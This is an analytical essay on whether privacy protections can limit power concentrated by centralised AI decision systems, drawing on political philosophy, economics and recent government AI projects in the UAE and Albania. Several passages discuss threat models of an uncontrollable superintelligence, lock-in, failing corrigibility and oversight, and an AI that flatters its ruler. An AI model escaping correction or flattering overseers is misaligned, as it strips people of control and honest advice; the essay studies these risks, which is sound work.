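# Can privacy protections resist the concentration of power by centralised AI decision systems?

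## The question and the ideas it rests on

A centralised AI decision system is an AI system, or a set of systems under one authority, that makes or steers decisions for a whole population. A government might use one to assess benefit claims, pick tax returns for audit and choose which streets the police patrol. A company might use one to score almost every applicant for credit in a country. Some people hope that such a system would govern better than officials do, since it has no relatives to favour and can look at every case. Others fear that the people who control it, or the system itself, would have power over everyone. Some people propose privacy protections as a remedy, reasoning that limiting what the system may know about people would limit what it can do to them.

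Privacy rules can prevent some uses of power but not others. Suppose a widow claims housing benefit, and the system that handles her claim can also read her bank records. It finds a regular payment from her son, counts it as income and stops the benefit. A rule that kept bank records from the benefits office would have prevented this, but it would not have stopped the office from cutting housing benefit by a tenth for every claimant, which requires no knowledge of any individual. The rule might also have cost her money, since the system could have used the same records to find that she was entitled to payments she had never claimed.

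In this report, a privacy protection is any legal, technical or organisational limit on collecting, combining, inferring or using information about people. The definition includes inference because a system that never receives a person's medical file may still infer their illness from what they buy.

Concentration of power means that a few people, organisations or systems gain control over others that those others cannot effectively contest. A benevolent system, one that aims at the good of the people it rules, can concentrate power as thoroughly as a cruel one, because those people may still be unable to refuse its decisions, contest them or replace it. Republican philosophers use the word domination for subjection to a power that can interfere in people's choices in ways they do not control, whether or not it does interfere.

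### Who holds the power

"Rule by AI" can mean that officials or executives rule and an obedient AI carries out what they want. It can also mean that the AI makes the decisions and nobody can effectively direct it. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a way to tell these apart. On his account, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do, whether by making his life go better or worse, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. Roughly, an agent very likely has such power if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent.

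A program that only applies fixed rules fails this test, so the power belongs to the people who installed it. Lazar thinks that a system may itself hold the power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that its makers and users cannot effectively control. The system doesn't have to be conscious for the argument to work, but much depends on what counts as effective control. Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users, and one might object that the companies behind them can retrain or withdraw them at any time.

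When officials rule through an obedient AI system, a limit on data has to bind those officials, whereas a limit on an AI that rules by itself works only if the AI cannot remove it. But people who can reliably keep data from an AI already have some effective control over it. So the more completely an AI rules, the less protection we can expect from a limit that its own operators maintain.

### What such power needs

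Either sort of ruler needs four things. It needs authority, so that banks, courts and clerks treat its output as decisions rather than advice. It needs information about the people it governs, and enough computing capacity to turn millions of records into millions of decisions. Finally, it needs a way to enforce those decisions on people who object to them.

Enforcement used to depend on police officers, bailiffs and inspectors, any of whom might refuse an order. Software partly removes the need for them. Lazar uses the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for controlling behaviour by making an unwanted act impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. Copyright software that blocks copying of a film is a mild example. A national payment system that declined every purchase by a banned organisation would be a much stronger one.

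AI has also made information about people easier to gather. Lazar points out that watching people by hand takes a great deal of labour and money, while automated watching takes little of either. With face recognition, a large network of cameras can track nearly a whole population. The labour and money that surveillance required may once have protected ordinary people better than any statute did, and automation is removing that protection.

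Privacy protections act directly on only one of the four needs, information. They can weaken enforcement indirectly, since police cannot arrest organisers whom they cannot identify. But authority and enforcement also affect access to information, probably more strongly, since a ruler with authority can pass a law that opens the files and a ruler with police can seize a phone. A ruler who lacks personal data can still impose a curfew or a flat cut in housing benefit, but cannot target people as precisely.

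### What a protection might achieve

First, a protection might stop decisions aimed at a particular person. If nothing connects the widow's bank account to her claim, the system cannot use the account to single her out. This is what most people mean by privacy.

A more ambitious aim is to keep the ruler ignorant about the population. A ruler may want to know which districts would tolerate a new tax, how deep a cut people would accept before they protested, or which message moves undecided voters. Hiding one person does almost nothing to conceal these patterns. Economists call it a data externality when one person's decision to share data affects other people because the data help to predict them too. If a few thousand widows let the system read their bank records, it can make a fair guess about the widows who declined.

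Knowledge of patterns is enough to give someone a good deal of power. Lazar gives the example of someone who can sway each voter only very slightly in an evenly divided electorate. With ten million voters, moving 50,000 from one side to the other produces a margin of 100,000, though hardly any individual has felt much pressure. A well-meaning ruler also wants such knowledge. In economic theory, the social planner is an imagined central decision-maker who picks the best outcome for society by a stated measure, and it must first learn what people want. Keeping a benevolent ruler ignorant therefore makes it harder for that ruler to choose what is best for society.

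Lastly, a protection might keep room for opposition to organise. Opponents of a government have to find one another, talk, raise money and agree on a plan, and they must do most of this before they are strong enough to do it in the open. Information about their connections, such as who phones whom, who attended which meeting and who paid for the hall, puts them in danger. Keeping this information from the government also helps citizens who never protest, because they benefit from other people's resistance. This effect bears most directly on concentration of power, which by definition depends on whether people can contest the control others have over them.

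### Which protections depend on an obedient ruler

Legal rules forbid uses of data that remain physically possible. The most important for this subject is purpose limitation, which bars an authority that collected data for one purpose from using them for another without new authorisation. The tax office may hold a complete record of the widow's income, and only the law and courts willing to apply it keep that record from the police. The growth of SAVE, a United States database for checking immigration status, into a tool for checking citizens suggests that new authorisation may be easy to obtain.

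Keeping databases separate makes forbidden uses of the data laborious as well as illegal. Each agency keeps its records on its own system, ideally without an identity number shared across agencies. Anyone who wants to combine the records must then match names and addresses and get several offices to cooperate, any of which may object or warn the public. These obstacles delay misuse, but they do little more than that against a ruler who commands all the offices and has software that matches records well.

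Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. The protection it gives depends on who holds that key. If the tax office encrypts its files and keeps the key, thieves can't read them but the government still can. If two people encrypt their messages with keys that exist only on their phones, an official who intercepts a message can't read it, even if the law allows it. The official can often still find out who wrote to whom and when, and can seize a phone or ban the software. Encryption also does less where the ruler has a recognised claim to the information. A benefits office can use techniques for computing on encrypted data, for example, but it still learns the result it asked for.

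Statistical noise is small random errors added to records or published figures so that totals stay roughly right but single entries become unreliable. Its strictest form, differential privacy, guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Where the noise is added matters a great deal. A census office that adds noise just before publication still holds the exact records, so protection against the government again depends on law. If each person's own device adds the noise before sending anything, the office never has the exact record to misuse. In both cases the office learns about the population, which is why it collects the data.

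Only encryption with privately held keys and noise added to data at the source still offer much protection against a ruler who ignores the law. Both last only as long as people can own devices that do what their owners want.

### Why irreversibility raises the stakes

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that is very hard or impossible to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an extreme form that they call permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may still live in material comfort. They argue that delegation to AI does not amount to this by itself, because people may still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this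 view, whether people keep these powers matters more than how much work an AI does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those ways out. Each year, a good government has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad, and people have a 20 per cent chance of removing a bad one. Good spells then last 100 years on average and bad spells five, so the society spends about 5 per cent of its time under bad rule over the long run. If people lose the means of removal and nothing else changes, a government that turns bad stays bad, and the chance that this has happened is about 40 per cent after 50 years and about 87 per cent after 200.

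A defender of benevolent AI rule could reply that a well-built system might have no chance of turning bad, so lock-in would preserve something good. That position is coherent, but it requires the defender to be right about both the system and its values on the day it is installed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that value lock-in could freeze present moral and political views before people have had time to develop better ones. They count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among existential risks, which are disasters from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They argue that such risks call for prevention because nobody gets to learn from the failure. The same reasoning counts against any privacy protection that works only while the ruler obeys the law, because it would fail at about the time people came to need it.

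### How close present governments come

No government has yet handed the main decisions about its population to one AI system. The United Arab Emirates has perhaps declared the most ambitious plans, but its working systems mostly handle routine transactions. On 25 November 2026 its Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out sequences of actions. The strategy aims to bring such AI into 50 per cent of government operations, services and procedures, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. It told every federal body to connect its services to Mira, an assistant that the public can use from March 2027.

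The systems already in use are more modest. In Abu Dhabi, a platform called TAMM, with 3.8 million users, renews certain licences and medical appointments before anyone asks, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). More consequential uses have begun to follow. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* lists procurement and tax auditing among the areas where the government's first agents will work. Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, said in October 2026 that the government had judged about 30 per cent of its services too risky for AI, and that any decision affecting a person's livelihood was a "red line". It is not obvious how an agent that works on tax audits can respect that limit, since an audit can ruin a small business.

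Al Olama also described a "control tower" to which every federal AI agent must connect. It logs what each agent does and how it reached its decision, and both people and AI systems audit the agents continuously. He said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. These are sensible precautions against an AI that exceeds its authority, but they do much less about people who rule through AI that obeys them, because the government that gives the agents their orders also owns the logs.

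Albania's example is more famous but has less substance. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders incorruptible. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for Diella's establishment and functioning. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real part in decisions. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en trama de licitaciones*.

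Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. El País reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for this. But using software that cannot be bribed does not stop corrupt officials from taking bribes. The opposition has also asked the Constitutional Court who is accountable for any decisions Diella may make.

In November 2026 Rama went further and announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. He promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported. Under the plan described in Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, companies will no longer have to gather documents for each bid, because the state will keep a virtual file on every business and manage it through Diella.

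## Philosophical arguments about benevolent rule and privacy

### The case for a benevolent central AI

Since Plato, some philosophers have held that the people who know most should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that no identifiable group has ever shown the knowledge or the virtue that ruling requires. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, might have the knowledge that Dahl thought out of reach. That might weaken his objection, and anyone who still opposed the system's rule would need a reason that doesn't depend on human weakness.

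Suppose a superintelligence ran the housing benefit claimed by the widow in the earlier example. It would have no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. It could read the millionth file as carefully as the first and work out how a new rule would affect each claimant before anyone lost money. A good official does some of this for the few people she meets.

The defender can draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. On Rost's account, Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people who follow it act more in line with the reasons they already have. The widow already has good reason to claim what the law owes her, so if the system's instructions get her there more reliably than her own reading of the forms, she has a reason to follow them. She needs to be able to judge the system's record, but not to understand how it reached its instructions.

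Impartiality can also have a fairly exact meaning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers have borrowed a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the system's own, obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number can represent how good an outcome x is for person i. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

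U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should treat each possibility as equally likely. Theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen limit what any method of combining preferences can achieve, but the formula at least defines what an impartial ruler would aim to do.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes an AI that learns everyone's values and maximises an average of their scores, after applying a function to each score that makes gains to the least satisfied count for more. Suppose two homeowners and a widow score two policies out of ten. The homeowners each give policy A 9 and policy B 6, while the widow gives A 1 and B 5. A plain sum favours A by 19 to 17. If the function is the square root, A totals 7 and B about 7.1, so the system chooses B.

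Hibbard also shows that a small change would turn this system into a private tool. Its owners could replace the equal weights with unequal ones, for instance in proportion to their shareholdings, or put all the weight on one person, without changing the rest of the design.

### Would secure power improve a ruler?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that even a system that gives one person all the weight would probably turn out well. The essay, published in August on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, considers a human ruler who has an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and no rivals. It therefore defends rule by people who use an AI, and barely addresses rule by an AI itself.

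Herd starts from the premise that most people wish others more good than ill. He argues that past rulers behaved worse than this would suggest because of their circumstances. They feared that losing power would mean death for themselves and their families, they wanted other people's land and labour, and their subordinates lied to them. He cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that production suffered for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get a true answer to any question. Even a slight preference for other people's welfare would then be enough. Herd expects most such rulers to become better people over decades or centuries of safe reflection.

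Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that a truly horrible person wins control at 1 to 10 per cent. He also warns that a decent ruler might make an enormous moral mistake, such as failing to see that some AI systems can suffer, and never correct it. The ruler might also want something bizarre, demand adulation or let whole cultures disappear. Herd would prefer to slow or pause the building of such AI, and he defends concentration only as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons.

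These percentages are one person's judgement about a situation that has never occurred, and Herd says he is very uncertain about them. His premises are easier to examine, and he defended them against the pseudonymous critic cousin_it and several readers in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026).

Herd guesses that under 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, and he grants that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the chance that one of them gains control is 0.1 divided by 1.09, or about 9 per cent. The tenfold figure is invented, but it doesn't seem outlandish for a contest to control the world, and it already puts the risk near the top of Herd's range. The odds get worse if good people refuse to take over,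 as a reader suggested they might even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd answered that their AI would convince them that refusing was worse, but an AI that can argue decent people out of that scruple can presumably argue them out of others.

A ruler can also do great harm without being sadistic. cousin_it cites Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Since the same man ruled both, cousin_it attributes the contrast to the difference in power. Herd attributes it to the rubber trade, and replies that a ruler with a superintelligence would need nobody's labour. Both explanations fit the case. But a ruler who needs nothing from people may still have plans for them, and cousin_it imagines one who puts gay people through conversion therapy because his religion requires it. Herd gives much stronger reasons to expect a secure ruler to be less greedy and fearful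 than to expect him to have weaker convictions.

Herd also relies on the AI to keep the ruler from error. cousin_it replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will insist on a yes-man AI. Herd thinks that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember asking. Yet in a footnote to the longer essay he concedes that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and will tend to tell their AI to flatter them. This concession damages his account of moral improvement, which depends on honest advice. Honest advice also works best on mistakes of fact. Statistics about housing benefit will not show a ruler that he is wrong to believe that widows ought to live with their sons.

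The remaining possibility is that the ruler corrects himself over time. Herd finds it unlikely that anyone would stick to a foolish plan for centuries, and even a 1 per cent yearly chance of reconsidering adds up to 63 per cent after one century and over 99 per cent after five. One reader of the debate objected that the ruler might first ask the AI to change him in a way that makes reconsidering almost impossible. Let p be the yearly chance that he reconsiders, and q the yearly chance that he closes his mind for good. The chance that he ever reconsiders is then p/(p + q), however long he lives. If p and q are equal, it is one half. The long horizon therefore helps only if rulers are much more likely to reconsider than to close their minds for good, and a ruler who faces no election and no rival has little outside pressure to reconsider.

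### Pettit and Sparrow on kind masters

Even if Herd is right and the ruler stays kind forever, republican philosophers would deny that his subjects are free. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains why by comparing three accounts of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it stops you from doing what you want. An objection from Isaiah Berlin implies that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that freedom requires every door to be open, including those you don't want to use. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes, because you then walk through only with his permission. Pettit calls this power standby control, and he counts it as control even if the doorkeeper never uses it.

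Pettit's 1997 definition of domination covers the power to interfere in someone's choices only if that power is "arbitrary". Interference is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests and opinions of the people affected, so even a wise and generous decision may be arbitrary. Taxation need not be arbitrary, provided that taxpayers can contest it effectively. Pettit also offers a rough test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

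Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might decide to keep us as pets if we are lucky. A kind owner may let a pet roam the house but can stop this at any moment. Sparrow argues that people under a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position and would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

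Sparrow thinks that a government leaves its citizens free only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people could not overthrow one, which is why they worry about making it friendly. A defender might answer that a friendly AI would ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful servant in many settings, but on his view people governed by an AI they could not stop would still not be free.

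Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to harm people if it did want to. To leave them free, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether something so limited would count as an agent. Fixed motives would also preserve any mistakes the designers had made about human interests. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

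Sparrow's argument is about rule by an AI, but it applies at least as strongly to Herd's human ruler, whose subjects would be exposed to a person's whims and would have a superintelligence blocking any remedy.

### Luck's reply, and where the disagreement lies

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is something that people ought to want.
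2. If they ought to want freedom, they ought to want a life without domination.
3. If they ought to want a life without domination, they ought to hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.
4. So they ought to hope that there is never one.

Premise 1 looks uncontroversial, and premise 2 follows from Pettit's definition of freedom. Premise 3 rests on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

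Luck then replaces the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as an agent who can do anything, knows everything, is free from irrational influences and is therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's reasons also apply to this God, whose interference would be benevolent but beyond our control. God might listen to us, but we could not overthrow God and could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Even Sparrow's doubt about agency loses some of its force, since most philosophers would call a perfectly good God an agent even though such a God cannot want to do wrong. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore also hope that there is no God, not even a perfectly good one. Those who find this conclusion unacceptable must reject one of the argument's premises.

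Luck gives up premise 1. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. Our friendly AI would stop the attack if it could act against our interests, but otherwise the attack would go ahead. Luck thinks the AI that can stop us is plainly better, even though it dominates us. His other example is parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents need some arbitrary power over their children, because a society could not remove it without sacrificing the care and intimacy children need. Luck therefore proposes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. With this weaker premise, the conclusion no longer follows.

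The two philosophers agree on more than their titles suggest. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us less free, and Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet. They disagree about how much freedom is worth and about what we can assume about the ruler. I think the second disagreement matters more to anyone who has to decide whether to accept such a ruler. Luck's reply works for an agent that interferes only when interfering is right. God meets this condition by definition, but whether an AI met it would depend on what its builders managed to do, and Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would. He has shown that the loss of freedom is not a decisive objection to the best AI we can imagine. But people choosing whether to install an actual AI might misjudge it and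 would want some way to remove it if they had, and Sparrow argues that they would have no way to do so.

Luck's examples also support a more limited authority than general rule. An AI could have the power to stop a massacre without any power over housing benefit. Parents lose their authority when their children grow up, and courts can take it away sooner.

### Objections to any single party in charge

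Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that no one should hold this kind of power, however good their intentions. *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026) responds to a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei suggested, while stressing how uncertain he was, that in one possible future economy AI systems would give people resources according to what the systems judged worth rewarding. Barak thinks this would make the AI a parent and adult humans its children, and he sees little difference between such a parent and a benevolent dictator.

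Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, and he worries that its rising cost will concentrate power by default. Some people would accept this for the sake of safety, but he answers that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom. The United States faced real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he says that in hindsight giving up freedom for safety was not worth it. He credits the country's survival to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He doesn't explain how to keep power dispersed while the best systems need enormous data centres. The country also survived the threats in his historical examples, so we can't learn much from them about a threat that it might not survive.

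Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone would build an impartial planner. Every developer with a realistic chance of doing so has to raise capital and obey its host country's government, even if it has a declared social mission. Investors and governments have little reason to pay for a system that gives a stranger's interests the same weight as their own. If someone tried anyway, the attempt would centralise immense power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a "tyranny of creator values", or in Hibbard's terms, a system whose builder chooses the weights.

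This is a claim about incentives, and an unusually public-spirited government or a treaty could prove it wrong. It gives little reassurance to people who fear a central AI, though, because the same incentives leave a partial planner as likely as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems, each following norms negotiated by the people with a stake in it. People who could never agree on one ranking of every possible outcome may still agree that an assistant must not help one user harm another.

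Rost considers a more modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has constitutional authority over one domain, such as checking compliance with treaties, and elected governments keep authority over everything else. These governments can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, and then applies six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary.

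| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails if human minds cannot follow its reasoning; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, demand explanations and impose sanctions | In doubt; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | In doubt; depends on unsolved technical problems |
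| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest its decisions | Fails because of the gap in ability itself; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails as its mandate spreads; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Fails because everything depends on one system; several AI systems might help |

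Decisions by an AI system can lack legitimacy because its reasoning is hidden or because people cannot understand it. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, judges used a risk score whose workings the developer kept as a trade secret. Disclosure would fix that kind of opacity. But a superintelligence might publish its full reasoning and still leave everyone baffled, and no disclosure rule could fix that. Good results would not make its rule legitimate either. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better may therefore give orders.

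Rost's most useful observation is that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together. If a central bank says little about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. With a superintelligence, citizens need to be able to judge what it is doing to follow its reasoning, as do overseers to evaluate its work and opponents to contest it. If they lack that ability, they lose every check at once. Its authority might also spread without any seizure of power, because legislatures that saw it perform well could hand it one new task after another, each by a proper vote.

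Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, which might seem to guarantee that an undemocratic ruler fails them. He replies that the test is not rigged, because existing unelected institutions do well on some conditions and badly on others. This won't persuade a defender of benevolent rule who cares only about results, but Rost also argues that people can judge a ruler by results only if they have their own standard and some way to notice when the ruler falls short of it. A superintelligence could shape the measures by which they judge it. Raz's theory of authority faces the same difficulty.

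### What an impartial ruler has to know

Hibbard saw that his proposal would leave people very little privacy. To give everyone's values equal weight, the system would have to know each person well enough to predict how they would value any conceivable outcome. He calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he thinks that intrusive AI is coming anyway, and that one built on everybody's values would be the least bad kind. An AI that served only a few owners would also have reason to watch everyone, since knowing more about other people would help it serve its owners better.

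Hibbard considers letting people opt out at two levels. At the milder level, a person refuses to deal with the AI agent that would interview them about their values. The system still observes them and counts their values, though perhaps less accurately. At the stronger level, the system observes the person only incidentally, for example when they talk to someone it is observing, and gives their values no weight. Their only protection is that other people may care about them.

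The stronger opt-out would hurt the widow in the earlier example. When the system counted her, it chose policy B, which gave her 5. If she takes the stronger opt-out, the system counts only the homeowners, A beats B by 6 to about 4.9, and she gets 1. She may not gain much secrecy either, since other widows' data would still help the system predict her.

A secret ballot lets a person's preferences count without officials learning how she voted. Hibbard's design has no similar protection, because it estimates people's values by watching them. A central AI could hold votes or accept anonymous submissions instead, but it would then know much less about what each person wants. That knowledge was a large part of the case for letting it rule.

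### Privacy that a ruler can withdraw

Republican theorists have often been wary of privacy, suspecting that people would use it to avoid their civic duties. In *A republican account of the value of privacy*, Roberts (2015) argues that they should value it, because losing privacy can place someone under another's dominating power. He thinks this can happen when the loss leads to interference, when the person knows of the loss but suffers no interference, and when the person never learns of it. Suppose an official reads a widow's letters and learns that she has a lodger she never declared. He may report her. If he only lets her know what he has read, she will be careful to stay on good terms with him. If he tells nobody, he can still report her whenever he likes. Roberts's thesis, *Privacy in the republic*, adds that citizens need privacy to take part in self-government, which republicans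 regard as the most effective way to secure freedom.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more broadly in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that whoever holds personal data can predict and influence the people it describes, so a society that wants power to stay with its citizens must keep control of the data with them too. She regards privacy as collective, since one person's disclosures expose others. Taken literally, the title goes too far, because a government can make a flat cut in housing benefit without any personal data. But Véliz and Roberts both explain why people should worry about a file on them that nobody has yet used against them.

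Suppose a ruler promises not to read anyone's letters and keeps the promise, though only its own good will holds it back. On Pettit's account, its subjects' privacy still depends on the ruler's permission. Pettit defines freedom in terms of others' capacity to interfere, and the ruler's restraint does not reduce that capacity. Its subjects are therefore less free than people whose letters the ruler cannot read, even if it never opens anyone's letters.

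Such privacy may still be worth having. Pettit accepts that freedom from interference matters when we compare two regimes that do equally well or badly by republican standards, and most people would prefer a dictator who did not read their letters. The good ruler Luck describes would presumably leave them unread unless it had a serious wrong to prevent. Its subjects would live more comfortably but have no more control over it.

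Rulers differ, however, in how easily they can end privacy. Luck notes that Pettit treats non-domination as a matter of degree. A ruler who must first pass a law or send police to collect phones gives people time to warn each other, destroy papers or leave the country. A superintelligence that could read everything secretly and at once would give no notice. Legal conditions may also make privacy harder to end. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) recounts how, during public emergencies, the European Data Protection Board and the Council of Europe insisted that restrictions on freedom be proportionate and temporary. Such conditions do little to reduce a ruler's power unless somebody else decides when the emergency is over.

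A ruler who ends privacy also cannot recover information that was never recorded. Véliz gives an example from the Second World War. The Dutch population register recorded religion, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews, whereas the French census had not recorded religion for decades. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands and about a quarter of those in France. Historians point to other differences between the two occupations, so the difference in records can explain only part of the gap. The more AI can infer missing facts from existing records, the less their absence protects people.

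The value of delay and secrecy depends on what people can do with them. A human ruler whose AI still needs engineers, soldiers and clerks to carry out its decisions has reason to fear that opponents who can talk in private will persuade some of those people to refuse. Opponents of the superintelligence that Sparrow describes could plot in complete secrecy and still be unable to remove it. They would have needed privacy earlier, while they could still prevent anyone from putting it in charge.

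## Economic theory: what a central decision-maker needs to know

### Choosing what to maximise

A ruler that wants to serve everyone must first decide what this means when people want different things. Economists imagine a social planner who must rank every possible outcome from best to worst for society. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked how a planner could derive such a ranking from people's preferences. The options might be policies, candidates or distributions of income, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, so the question applies to elections as well as planning. Arrow proved that no method can do this and also meet a few conditions that seem hard to reject.

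Majority voting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must choose how to save money on housing benefit. The options are a flat cut, a stricter means test and a longer wait for new claimants. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the means test, then the wait, then the cut. Cara prefers the wait, then the cut, then the means test. Two of the three prefer the cut to the means test, two prefer the means test to the wait, and two prefer the wait to the cut. Whichever option the planner picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

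Arrow's theorem covers any method that turns the rankings of a finite group of people into one consistent ranking for society, when there are at least three options. His conditions are roughly these:

1. The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher too.
3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
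4. Nobody is a dictator whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

No method meets all four. Majority voting meets the last three, but it gives no consistent ranking for Ann, Ben and Cara.

Arrow's theorem depends on the planner knowing only how each person ranks the options. Rankings can show that a widow would rather keep her benefit and that a homeowner would rather pay less tax, but not that she would lose her flat without the benefit while he would give up a restaurant meal to pay the tax. Arrow deliberately left such facts out because he thought that comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Amartya Sen and others disagreed and proposed giving the planner measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

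If scores mean the same thing for everybody, a planner can add them up or choose the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Either method works for any scores and has no dictator. Both violate condition 3 as Arrow stated it, because two populations with identical rankings may get different decisions if one feels more strongly. They still satisfy a weaker condition, that society's ranking of two options depends only on how well off people would be under those two.

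Both Harsanyi's weighted sum and Hibbard's averaged scores need comparable scores of this kind. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, explains why an AI could not get them from data on people's choices alone, however much it had. If someone is indifferent between two apples and three euros, the apples are worth three euros to her, and economists can value much larger changes in the same way. But her choices can't show whether three euros matter more to her than to a millionaire. A planner could instead compare things it can observe in everyone, such as income, health and legal rights, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed. Somebody would then have to decide which things to include and how much income a given improvement in health is worth.

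Kasy judges a small policy change by a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, but applies the weights to each person's gain or loss. Suppose a change would give the widow £10 a week and cost each of two homeowners £6. With equal weights, the total is 10 − 12 = −2, and the planner rejects the change. The planner accepts it if a pound to the widow counts more than 1.2 times as much as a pound to a homeowner. If it counts double, for example, the total is 20 − 12 = 8.

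Kasy points out that one can also do this calculation in reverse, inferring the weights from the policies a government chose and treating them as a measure of who has power. A government that rejects the change is acting as if a pound to the widow were worth at most £1.20 to a homeowner. An AI trained to imitate that government's past decisions would reproduce this weight, even though nobody had voted for it.

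Kasy's main claim is that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, but people in a society have different objectives, so almost any decision it makes will have winners and losers. He therefore thinks most discussion of aligning AI with "human" objectives leaves out the more common conflict, between the people who set the objective and everyone else. He proposes democratic control over objectives, data and computing power. Arrow's problem applies here too, because voting on the objective is itself a way of combining preferences. But voters can change an objective that turns out badly, which people may not be able to do if a planner chose it alone.

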